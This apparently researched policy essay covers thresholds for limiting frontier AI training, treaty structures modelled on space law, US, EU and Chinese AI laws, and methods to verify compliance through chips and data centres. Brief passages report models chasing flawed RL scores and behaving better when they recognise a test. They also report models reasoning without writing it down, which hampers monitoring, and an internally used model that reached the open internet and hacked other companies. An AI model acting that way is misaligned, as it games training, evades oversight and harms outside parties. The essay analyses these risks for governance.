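A limit of 0.89 on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

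Kaplan also thinks developers could make perplexity look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how training winds down or adding a second training objective. They wouldn't lose sales, because customers don't choose models for their perplexity. But a company that wanted a lower score on a broad capability test would have to sell a worse product or lie. This argument doesn't apply to a secret government project, which has no customers and could hide its abilities on either measure.

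Kaplan's last objection is that limiting only pretraining would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning (RL), which he considers riskier. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A badly designed scoring rule teaches the model to chase the score. Kaplan also published results from an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which the misbehavior score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the strongest, Fable 5.2.

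These results are weak evidence that better pretraining makes models safer. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, as Kaplan admits, so it may have behaved better than it would have outside a test. OpenAI worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan expects the AI systems used as monitors to improve as well, but results from four models made by one company can't show which risk is greater.

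Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project share several of these doubts. They think RL on today's pretrained models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. Companies would also keep discovering better pretraining methods that they weren't allowed to use, so capability could jump if the limit ended or a thief stole the methods. They still favor the proposal because it would gain some time and set a standard that others could improve, provided that a credible third party judged compliance.

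### Measuring what a model can do

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add a broad test of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is closest to what most people in this debate fear. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work on new models deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

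Better algorithms don't weaken a limit on capability, because a model that can do the forbidden thing breaks the limit however little compute it took to train. But nobody can test a model until it exists. Tests also become less useful as models improve, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. The problem seems worst in AI R&D, the area that matters most. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

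A rule that tested models only at release would miss unreleased ones, which a company can use to do AI research. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best model it had released. Kaplan suggests combining his measures with an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a company would wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research.

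### Limits on types of system and research

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a limit on combinations of abilities in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He separates autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well), and thinks the danger lies in systems that are strong in all three. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes is intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Developers could keep improving both, while systems that combined all three properties would face the strictest rules.

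A limit on systems that are autonomous, general and intelligent describes what people fear better than any FLOP threshold does, and it would leave most useful AI alone. But it is harder to enforce, because autonomy is easy to add later. A programmer can take a general, intelligent chatbot, give it tools and a goal, and run it in a loop. The resulting system falls into the restricted group even though the model's weights haven't changed, so inspectors would have to judge what other people could turn a model into.

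Aguirre therefore adds compute caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. The second cap, which equals the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s, puts at least some limit on inference. The training cap is a thousand times higher than the one Scher and colleagues want, and more than ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models used.

Limits on research are meant to stop the erosion at its source, but research has no natural unit of measurement. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose depends on telling general-purpose work from narrow work, and the transformer shows how hard that would be. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 in a paper about machine translation, a fairly narrow task, so a regulator might well have allowed it.

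Regulators could instead keep a list of forbidden topics and update it as the field changed. Publishing the list would show would-be cheats which ideas were worth pursuing, but scientists could hardly obey it if it were secret. Controls on compute would help, because researchers need large experiments to test whether a new algorithm works at scale, and operators of monitored data centers could refuse to run them. Theoretical work and small experiments would continue unless researchers chose to stop.

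### Who could change the limits, and how fast

Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the compute thresholds after the agreement takes effect. The two governments initially on the Executive Council could revise a threshold as soon as they agreed. Either could also block a change, unless the voting rules said otherwise, and would have a good reason to do so if its developers had just found a better algorithm.

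One remedy would be to make the cap fall by a fixed proportion every year unless both governments voted to keep it unchanged. UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 through a similar default. The proportion would be a guess. If the cap fell by two-thirds a year, it would soon restrict ordinary scientific work, so the governments would probably want a slower schedule if they believed the research ban was working.

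National and state laws are slower to change. California and New York would each have to amend their rules to lower the 10²⁶ threshold, which was still in place in December, six months after Anthropic began asking for a lower one. A treaty could avoid this delay by requiring parties to apply the council's most recent threshold, where their constitutions allow it.

Companies could change a voluntary limit on perplexity within days, but this means they could also loosen it, perhaps when one of them was about to reach it. Capability limits need a steady supply of new tests. A treaty could specify the forbidden ability, such as doing AI research without human help, and leave a technical body to replace tests when they stopped being useful. The body could do this within weeks without renegotiating the treaty, but it would have great power over which models counted as dangerous, and both the United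 States and China would want a say in choosing its members.

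## Binding companies and space agencies through their governments

A limit on AI training would bind the governments that accept it, but companies would decide whether to start a training run. Space law makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise AI companies, but they would need national laws to do so.

### From a treaty to a fine

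Suppose a treaty adopted the ban that Scher and colleagues propose on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would take five steps to reach a company:

1. The treaty obliges each party to prevent such runs on its territory, and by its own companies anywhere.
2. Each legislature makes an unapproved run an offense and gives a regulator the power to enforce the rule.
3. The regulator licenses developers and data centers, and can refuse or withdraw a license.
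4. Auditors and inspectors compare what the license allows with what the company has done.
5. A court or the regulator punishes violations heavily enough to outweigh the gain.

If a government skips a step, a company could carry out a forbidden run without breaking any law. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 already requires something like the first two steps. Its parties must pass criminal laws that cover everyone on their territory and their own nationals abroad. In the United States the second step is often unavoidable because, as the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), some treaties need an act of Congress before American courts can enforce them.

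Governments can leave the third step undone for decades. The Outer Space Treaty has required them to authorize and supervise private space activities since 1967. But Disruptive Competition Project's *Space-based Data Centers*, a post on a technology industry association's blog, notes that the United States licenses launches, radio spectrum and remote sensing but has no specific rules for newer activities, such as running AI data centers in orbit. The industry has an interest in light regulation, yet the post urges Congress to stop companies from seeking easier rules by registering under a "flag of convenience", as shipowners do.

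### The layers of the space station

The agreements behind the International Space Station connect governments to individual contractors. *The Legal Framework for the International Space Station* (St-Arnaud, Farand and colleagues, 2013), a presentation by lawyers for the five partner agencies, describes three tiers. The top tier is a 1998 agreement among the governments of the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries that count as one partner. The second consists of four memoranda of understanding, each between NASA and one of the other agencies. The third consists of implementing arrangements, in which the agencies settle the details. The agencies then sign contracts with companies.

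Each tier has to be consistent with the one above. The full text of the top agreement is in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), the law Canada passed to carry it out. Changes to the main text need ratification, but governments can change the annex, which lists the station's parts, by written agreement alone. By 2013 the partners had not needed to amend the agreement or the memoranda, because the lower tier had absorbed whatever came up. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement:

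| Layer | Space station | AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 1998 agreement | The ban, the duty to enforce it, and rules on jurisdiction and liability |
| Annex | List of each partner's modules | Compute thresholds and lists of monitored sites |
| Agencies | Memoranda with NASA | Agreements between national AI regulators on inspections and reports |
| Companies | Contracts | Licenses for developers and contracts for chips and cloud services |

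The International Space Station partners also share costs without sending each other much money. Russia runs its own segment. In the rest of the station, NASA has 76.6 percent of the shared resources, Japan 12.8, the European Space Agency (ESA) 8.3 and Canada 2.3, and they divide the common operating costs in the same proportions. ESA agreed in 2012 to cover its share by building a service module for NASA's Orion spacecraft. A country with no frontier developer could similarly cover its share of an AI agreement's costs by supplying inspectors or equipment.

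The International Space Station is a better model for organizing an AI agreement than for reaching one. Its partners all wanted to build the same thing, and none had to check whether another was secretly building its own station. NASA also led the project and was a party to every memorandum of understanding. China would be very unlikely to accept an American regulator in that position, so the AI regulators would have to deal with each other as equals or through a joint body.

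### Who answers for an accident on the station

Each partner keeps jurisdiction over the modules it registers and over its own nationals anywhere on the station. An American working in the Japanese laboratory therefore remains under American jurisdiction. If the American commits a crime there, the United States has the first chance to prosecute. Japan can prosecute only if, within 90 days of the two governments consulting, the United States either agrees or fails to give an assurance that it will send the case to its own prosecutors.

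An AI agreement needs a similar rule because the country where a company is based and the country where it trains could each leave enforcement to the other. The deadline would have to be much shorter. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, so a company could finish three forbidden runs in 90 days. A treaty could let the second country at least stop the chips within a day or two and leave prosecution for later.

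The partners agreed not to sue each other for damage. Under this "cross-waiver", if a European contractor's equipment ruins a Japanese company's experiment, the Japanese company bears the loss. The waiver applies only when both the cause and the victim of the damage are taking part in station activities. It also has exceptions, including willful misconduct, disputes over intellectual property, and claims by injured people or their families. The partners remain liable under the Liability Convention if part of the station falls to Earth and damages an outsider's property.

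Each partner must pass the waiver on to its contractors and users, who must pass it on to their own subcontractors. A US regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile ensures that NASA's agreements include the waiver. If a partner fails to pass it on, the others can claim for the resulting damage.

Governments sharing an AI facility could reasonably waive claims against each other for broken servers or lost revenue, since the prospect of such claims might deter them from taking part. But the waiver shouldn't cover claims by people outside the project, who would never have agreed to the risk.

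### How the European Space Agency takes on duties

A joint AI project could fall outside a treaty that binds only states if it belonged to an international organization. The European Space Agency (ESA) faced this problem because international organizations cannot join the Outer Space Treaty, as it explained in a paper for the UN's legal subcommittee on space (European Space Agency, 2018). Three later space treaties, on rescue, liability and registration, let an organization declare that it accepts their rights and duties if it conducts space activities and most of its members belong to both the treaty in question and the Outer Space Treaty. ESA has accepted all three. It accepted the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* in September 1976 (United Nations Treaty Series, 1977).

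The convention also makes an organization's members liable, in case the organization can't pay. A victim's government must claim from the organization first. If the organization hasn't paid what it owes within six months, that government can claim from the member states that are parties to the convention. Within ESA, the countries taking part in a program share the compensation in proportion to their contributions. If three countries had paid 50, 30 and 20 percent of the cost of a satellite that caused €100 million of damage, they would owe €50 million, €30 million and €20 million.

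An AI treaty could require any international project to accept the treaty's limits and inspections before receiving chips, and could make the project's member states liable for its debts. Those states would still have to do the policing. On the International Space Station, for example, ESA registers Europe's laboratory, but its member states kept the power to prosecute crimes.

### National laws a treaty could build on

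Some of the necessary domestic law already exists. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and place most of their duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union and China have taken different approaches.

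| Law | What it requires | What a treaty would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports within 15 days | Licenses, independent audits and a way to stop a training run |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, a filing with a new state office and incident reports within 72 hours | Licenses, independent audits and inspections of chips |
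| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Audits against limits set by governments |
| EU AI Act, for the largest models | Testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity and incident reports | Coverage of military AI and of models kept inside a company |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Security assessments and registration for many public services | Compute limits and coverage of internal research |

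The California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to write a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. A company can face a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. But the law sets no minimum for what a company must promise in the framework, and the company can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

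New York comes a little closer to licensing. Large developers must file a statement before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state, and they share the regulator's costs (*Cybersecurity Law Report's Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). A privately held company must also name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. That would help a treaty's inspectors trace a project hidden behind several companies. But developers do not need the regulator's permission, and the regulator does not have to find a model safe before training begins.

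Illinois adds an outside auditor, who will assess whether a company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Senate's text of the bill bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). It also lets a company restrict auditors' notes and require them to read documents on its premises. A treaty could use the same precautions to protect secrets from foreign inspectors, but its auditors would need to examine the chips as well as the paperwork.

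These laws can leave serious events unreported. IFP, a US think tank, notes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which a model it was using internally reached the open internet and hacked other companies. The two laws' definitions of a critical safety incident mostly involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A treaty would need to require reports of near misses too. It would also have to cover governments' own projects, because all three state laws exclude risks from lawful federal activity.

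Europe's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The European Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and the Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with at most $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a company could train a more dangerous one and keep it for its own research.

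China's rules have a similar gap. They apply to services offered to the public, regulate political content closely, and exempt research and internal use. The Chinese government probably has enough informal power to stop a company anyway, but foreign governments would have no way to see whether it had used that power.

Congress may replace the American state laws before any treaty exists. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that would preempt them for three years. The draft would also require audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators went further on enforcement with a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according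 to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to block models would give a treaty much of what it needs if that power covered training and internal use as well as public release.

### What company promises are worth

Governments have also asked companies to restrain themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the intolerable level. The promise covered companies in several countries without requiring a treaty. But each company chose its own thresholds, nobody could fine it for ignoring them, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

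The frameworks were still useful. They gave lawmakers a starting point, and California later required companies to publish such frameworks. They also let outsiders compare companies and notice when one weakened its promises.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. The company argued that stopping alone while less careful rivals continued could leave the world less safe. This may be true, but it makes a promise to stop least reliable when competition is closest, which is also when stopping would matter most. Even if the commitment had been part of a framework under California law, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing a justification.

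Some people inside the companies seem to agree that promises aren't enough. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. IFP calls the idea of pacing vague but thinks the government should prepare for it.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

If no company will stop alone, they could all agree to stop together. IFP notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both suggested they would support managing the pace of AI. But an agreement between their companies could be illegal. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule. If competitors agree not to release better products, they harm their customers in much the same way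 a cartel does.

Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to stop training because racing is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court held that the law doesn't allow a defense based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. The AI companies would be making an argument similar to the engineers'.

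It is uncertain how a court would treat such an agreement. Judges are usually more lenient towards shared safety standards or joint research than towards limits on output, and European law allows some restrictive agreements that benefit consumers. OpenAI's proposal for common limits on capability falls between a safety standard and a limit on output. The uncertainty alone could deter companies from joining, since private plaintiffs in the United States can win three times their losses.

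Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a joint plan to slow down, but a favorable answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. Congress could exempt such plans from antitrust law. A treaty carried out through national law would be simpler still, because a company that obeys a legal limit isn't conspiring with its rivals. Antitrust law therefore gives governments a reason to set the limits themselves, and gives companies that want to slow down a reason to lobby for those limits.

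### Chipmakers and cloud companies

Regulators could also work through the companies that supply developers. Because few companies make advanced chips, a government that licensed their sales would know where most new chips went. IFP recommends that the US Commerce Department track sales of American chips and close gaps in its export controls.

The space station's cross-waiver could be a model for tracking chips after their first sale. A chipmaker's license could require its customers to report where each chip is and to put the same duty in any contract to resell or lease it. Anyone who left the clause out would lose access to new chips. This wouldn't stop a smuggler who never intended to honor the contract, but it would show which buyer had lost track of the chips.

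Cloud companies know more about how customers use their chips. They can see how many a customer rents and for how long, so they could check for a license before renting out enough for a large training run. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs. But the biggest cloud companies are not neutral. Google trains its own frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. They could supply records, but Illinois's rule on financial interests would bar them from auditing the companies they have invested in.

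### One model, three countries

Suppose a company based in country A rents 1,000 H100-equivalents in country B, trains a model there and sells it in country C. The run will use 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which requires approval under the draft by Scher and colleagues. At 40 percent of their rated speed, the chips will finish in about two weeks, so the governments need to settle their roles before the run starts. If all three have joined a treaty, they could divide the work like this:

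| Country | Licenses | Inspects | Pays if the model causes damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the company's home | The company | Its records, staff and security | Shares compensation with B, then recovers it from the company |
| B, the host | The data center and the run | The chips and their logs, alongside foreign inspectors | Shares compensation with A |
| C, the market | The sale | The finished model, by testing it | Nothing, unless its own regulator was at fault |

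The host state should have the final say on whether a training run may start, because only it can send an inspector into the building or cut the power. The company's home state should also have to agree, since it remains responsible for the company abroad. Without the home state's consent as a requirement, the company could look for the host with the weakest regulator.

Companies would pay for routine supervision through license fees, as New York and Illinois plan. The cost would be small for a frontier developer. IFP wants the US government's AI testing center to have at least $84 million a year. If five companies split that equally, each would pay about $17 million.

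Now suppose the model causes $600 million of damage in C. C shouldn't have to prove which government made the mistake, so the treaty could let it claim the full amount from either A or B. The Liability Convention does this when two countries launch a satellite together. If A had missed that the company skipped its safety tests, while B had made a smaller error, A might pay $400 million and B $200 million. A would then try to recover the money from the company, which may already be bankrupt. The company's license should therefore require insurance, though no insurer could cover the worst disasters people fear from AI.

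Under today's laws, C might have the most influence. The three American state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and the EU also regulates foreign companies that sell in its market. But C would act after the model existed, and B might have no rules on training.

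The arrangement is weaker if B stays out of the treaty. A can still punish its company, but it can't inspect the data center. If the company then moves its headquarters to B, A loses most of its authority too. C can refuse to let the company sell its model, but that won't matter to a company that wants to use the model to build a better one. The remaining parties would have to cut off B's supply of chips or put pressure on its government.

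## Checking that everyone complies

A country can inspect its own data centers, but the other parties to a treaty need evidence that doesn't depend on that country's word. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of getting such evidence, partly by how much cooperation each requires. A government can study satellite images and customs data without the other country's consent, but it needs that consent for inspections. Chips with built-in reporting require new rules for chipmakers.

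Whatever the methods, inspectors have five jobs to do:

| Step | What inspectors learn | Secrets at risk | How a failure might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Where the chips are and how many there are | Locations of data centers, including military ones | Sales records show more chips than inspectors have counted |
| Track new chips | Who received each chip | Customers and prices | Chips appear for resale, or a buyer can't produce them |
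| Check what chips are doing | Whether they are training a model or running one | Model weights, algorithms and customers' data | Inspectors repeat a sample of the work and get different results |
| Look for undeclared sites | Whether a suspicious building contains chips | Whatever else the building contains | Unexplained power use, or a refusal to admit inspectors |
| Watch research | Whether people are doing banned work | Unpublished ideas and researchers' private lives | Specialists drop out of sight, or someone reports a project |

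### Counting the chips that already exist

Each government would declare its data centers and order companies to report their chips. Foreign inspectors would then visit to count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras to detect whether any chips are removed. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's main review of the subject, notes that inspectors could start immediately because none of this takes new technology. They wouldn't need to see model weights or data, though they would learn where a rival country keeps its chips.

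Big data centers are hard to hide. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft agreement, Scher (2025) says one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town. Companies also usually announce such sites. Small clusters are much harder to find. Scher hopes that most owners would obey a law to report them, since even eight H100s cost $200,000 or more and few individuals own that many. But a foreign government would have to trust the local police to enforce the law, and he admits that checking on the police would be difficult.

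Inspectors would have to count chips outside the famous AI companies too. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Cloud companies, Google, Meta and many smaller owners had the rest.

Without declarations, outsiders can only roughly estimate how many chips a country has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If China declared 2 million chips, an American inspector would have no good reason to believe or reject the figure.

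### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to count because so few factories make them. TSMC produces about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers. Scher thinks about three factories make nearly all the logic dies, the parts of AI chips that do the calculating, though he calls this speculative. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip's serial number, and every later owner would have to report selling, moving or scrapping a chip. The number of chips missing from a company would be the number it had received, minus those it had properly disposed of and those inspectors could find.

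The chip trade already has a discrepancy of this kind. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment at its sites equivalent to about 86,000, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That leaves about 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100-equivalents, unaccounted for. The reports don't prove where the missing chips went. Inspectors can tell from a discrepancy which company to question, but they still have to find the chips.

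Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000, and the researchers had to guess what share of diverted chips these covered. They thought it might be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

Critics of a treaty can fairly take this as a warning, since the United States tried to stop the trade and largely failed. But it acted without China's help, and selling the smuggled chips isn't illegal in China. A treaty would require both governments to prosecute smugglers and open their customs records. It would work much less well if either government was secretly buying the chips.

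The register would also have to cover every major chip designer. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips were equivalent to 2 million H100s, three times the estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the simplest way to stop forbidden training is to switch the chips off. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that inspectors could confirm this today by visiting the data centers and touching the chips to check that they were cold. But the chips would also stop serving customers.

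If the chips stay on, inspectors can look from outside for signs of training. MIRI's *Summary* of its review suggests recording how much power and network traffic known jobs use, then comparing a data center's readings with those patterns. This exposes few secrets, but an operator might be able to disguise forbidden work as permitted work, so MIRI doubts that the readings would reliably catch a determined cheat.

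Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. During large training runs, the groups constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, whereas a group answering customers' questions mostly sends and receives text. If a model has a trillion weights and an update takes one byte for each, a connection carrying a trillion bytes a second could send the update in one second. At a limit of 10 million bytes a second, it would take about 28 hours, while ordinary answers would still get through. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and switches, without reading the data. However, researchers are developing training methods that exchange updates less often, so the limit might not slow training for long.

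Stronger evidence would come from keeping records of the work and repeating some of it. Two proposals from the same line of research, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, show how rivals could do this without handing over their secrets:

1. Devices called network taps record the data that enters and leaves each group of chips.
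2. The operator keeps the records. The inspector gets only a signed hash of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record.
3. The inspector later picks some records at random, and the operator must load them into a sealed computer.
4. The sealed computer checks them against their hashes, repeats the work and reports the result in a format that both sides have agreed on.

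Inspectors can detect a forbidden training run by repeating a small sample of jobs. Suppose the rules limit each job to eight chips for an hour, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at realistic speeds. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 87,000 such jobs. If inspectors repeated one job in 10,000, they would expect to pick about nine from the forbidden run, and the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 6,000. This would work only if the taps recorded everything and the inspectors could recognize a training job when they repeated it.

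Even an honestly reported computation doesn't always give the same result when repeated, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. Software can force chips to use the same order. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that this slows the work by about 5 percent.

These systems are still at an early stage. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions, such as whether a tap can split an optical signal without weakening it too much, and whether factories can make enough taps in time. He wants someone to demonstrate that existing chips can be converted so that they can only run models.

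Inspectors may also want to wipe the chips' memory regularly so that a secret training run can't build up progress there. In an early test, the engineering firm Amodo Design apparently needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack and prove it had done so, and more than 100 terabytes of storage remained unwiped. Losing a day to each wipe would be impractical for a data center, but keeping long-term storage outside the racks might shorten the process to under an hour.

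Opinions are changing quickly. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* expressed doubt that governments could install such checks at short notice, but its author later decided that they probably could and expected prototypes within months. So far the evidence that the checks could be installed quickly comes mostly from designs and tests of individual parts.

### Chips that report on themselves

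Inspectors could check where a chip is without visiting it. A trusted server would send the chip a message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 km away. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Beijing. Using several servers could narrow down the location further.

The chip signs its answer with a secret digital key to show that the right chip has replied. MIRI warns that current chips can't protect their keys from a well-resourced attacker, who could then fake a location. Inspectors would detect this on occasional visits if they found that a chip wasn't at its reported location.

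Chips could also log their work and report it. This would give inspectors the most detail for the least effort, but the people being monitored would hold the monitoring equipment. One design adds a small separate computer to monitor each AI chip. This computer would have a simpler task than the chip, so it might be easier to secure.

### What existing hardware can verify

The most thorough study of what is feasible is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford. They assumed difficult conditions, in which developers could train models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, algorithms would improve quickly, and armies and spies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. They then considered which kinds of agreement governments could verify at the time and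 which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge about AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI in weapons | Very limited | Limited |

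A treaty on superintelligence falls mainly in the fourth row. Governments could therefore start a joint research project without new equipment, but they couldn't yet verify compliance with detailed rules on training without shutting down the chips or exposing companies' secrets.

Some of the technology needed to check compliance already exists. Leading AI chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets a chip process private data and prove which program it ran. Inspectors could use it to confirm that a company had run an approved program without seeing the company's data. Harack and colleagues think governments could quickly introduce these checks on part of the world's compute, but they want more research on whether the feature would withstand very sophisticated attacks.

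New features inside AI chips for checking compliance would probably take several years. Manufacturers would have to design and make the chips, and owners would have to replace a meaningful share of their old ones. Each side would also worry that the other's chips had hidden functions, and the known methods of checking an advanced chip's entire structure destroy the chip. Separate monitoring devices could be ready after as little as several months of focused work. Older factories could make them, and both sides could watch the production or test the finished devices.

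Both approaches need what Harack and colleagues call a neutral, mutually verified data center, which the parties would build and guard together. A company would supply its secret records, an inspector would supply secret tests, and neither would see the other's material. The parties would learn only whether the company had followed the rules. Nobody has yet fully worked out how to build a facility that both the United States and China would trust with such material.

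Plan A gives a more optimistic timeline. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told 80,000 Hours that a crash program could get new, monitored data centers working in six to 18 months. He puts the cost of the first monitoring hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, and expects monitoring to add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center, which would be $50 million to $500 million for a $50 billion data center. If governments bought the hardware in advance, existing data centers could keep serving customers during the change.

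The two forecasts differ partly because Plan A would publish most research, so its inspectors would have fewer secrets to protect. Both are estimates for equipment that nobody has used on this scale.

### Looking for undeclared sites

All these checks apply to chips that somebody has declared. To see what a secret data center could do, suppose that 1 percent of the world's chips stay hidden in one place. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 was 20 million H100-equivalents sold, and 1 percent of that is 200,000. In real training each does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so together they do 8 × 10¹⁹:

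10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁹) = 12,500 seconds, or about 3.5 hours

The stock has grown since then. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the stock has grown at the same rate, it will be about 50 million by the end of 2026.

| World stock | Hidden 1 percent | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 14 days |
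| 50 million | 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 6 days |

Even these times may be too long. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates an H100 at almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that speed, the times in the table would be about half as long. Inspectors also have to find a larger share of the chips as the stock grows. To leave no more than 200,000 hidden, they would have to find 99 percent of 20 million chips but 99.6 percent of 50 million.

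Now suppose that inspectors miss 5 percent of the 50 million chips, but this time the 2.5 million missing chips are scattered in separate clusters of 16. Each cluster would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Although the inspectors have missed five times as many chips as before, the danger is far smaller because no single owner has many of them. Inspectors should therefore spend more effort looking for large concentrations than finding the last few small clusters.

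This advice depends on how well distant clusters can work together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the largest successful decentralized training run reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. It also cites Plan A's estimate that someone would have to link 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which would be very hard to do in secret. Harack and colleagues' assumption about training across small data centers is much less reassuring. If they are right, inspectors would have to look for unusual network traffic and common ownership as well as big buildings.

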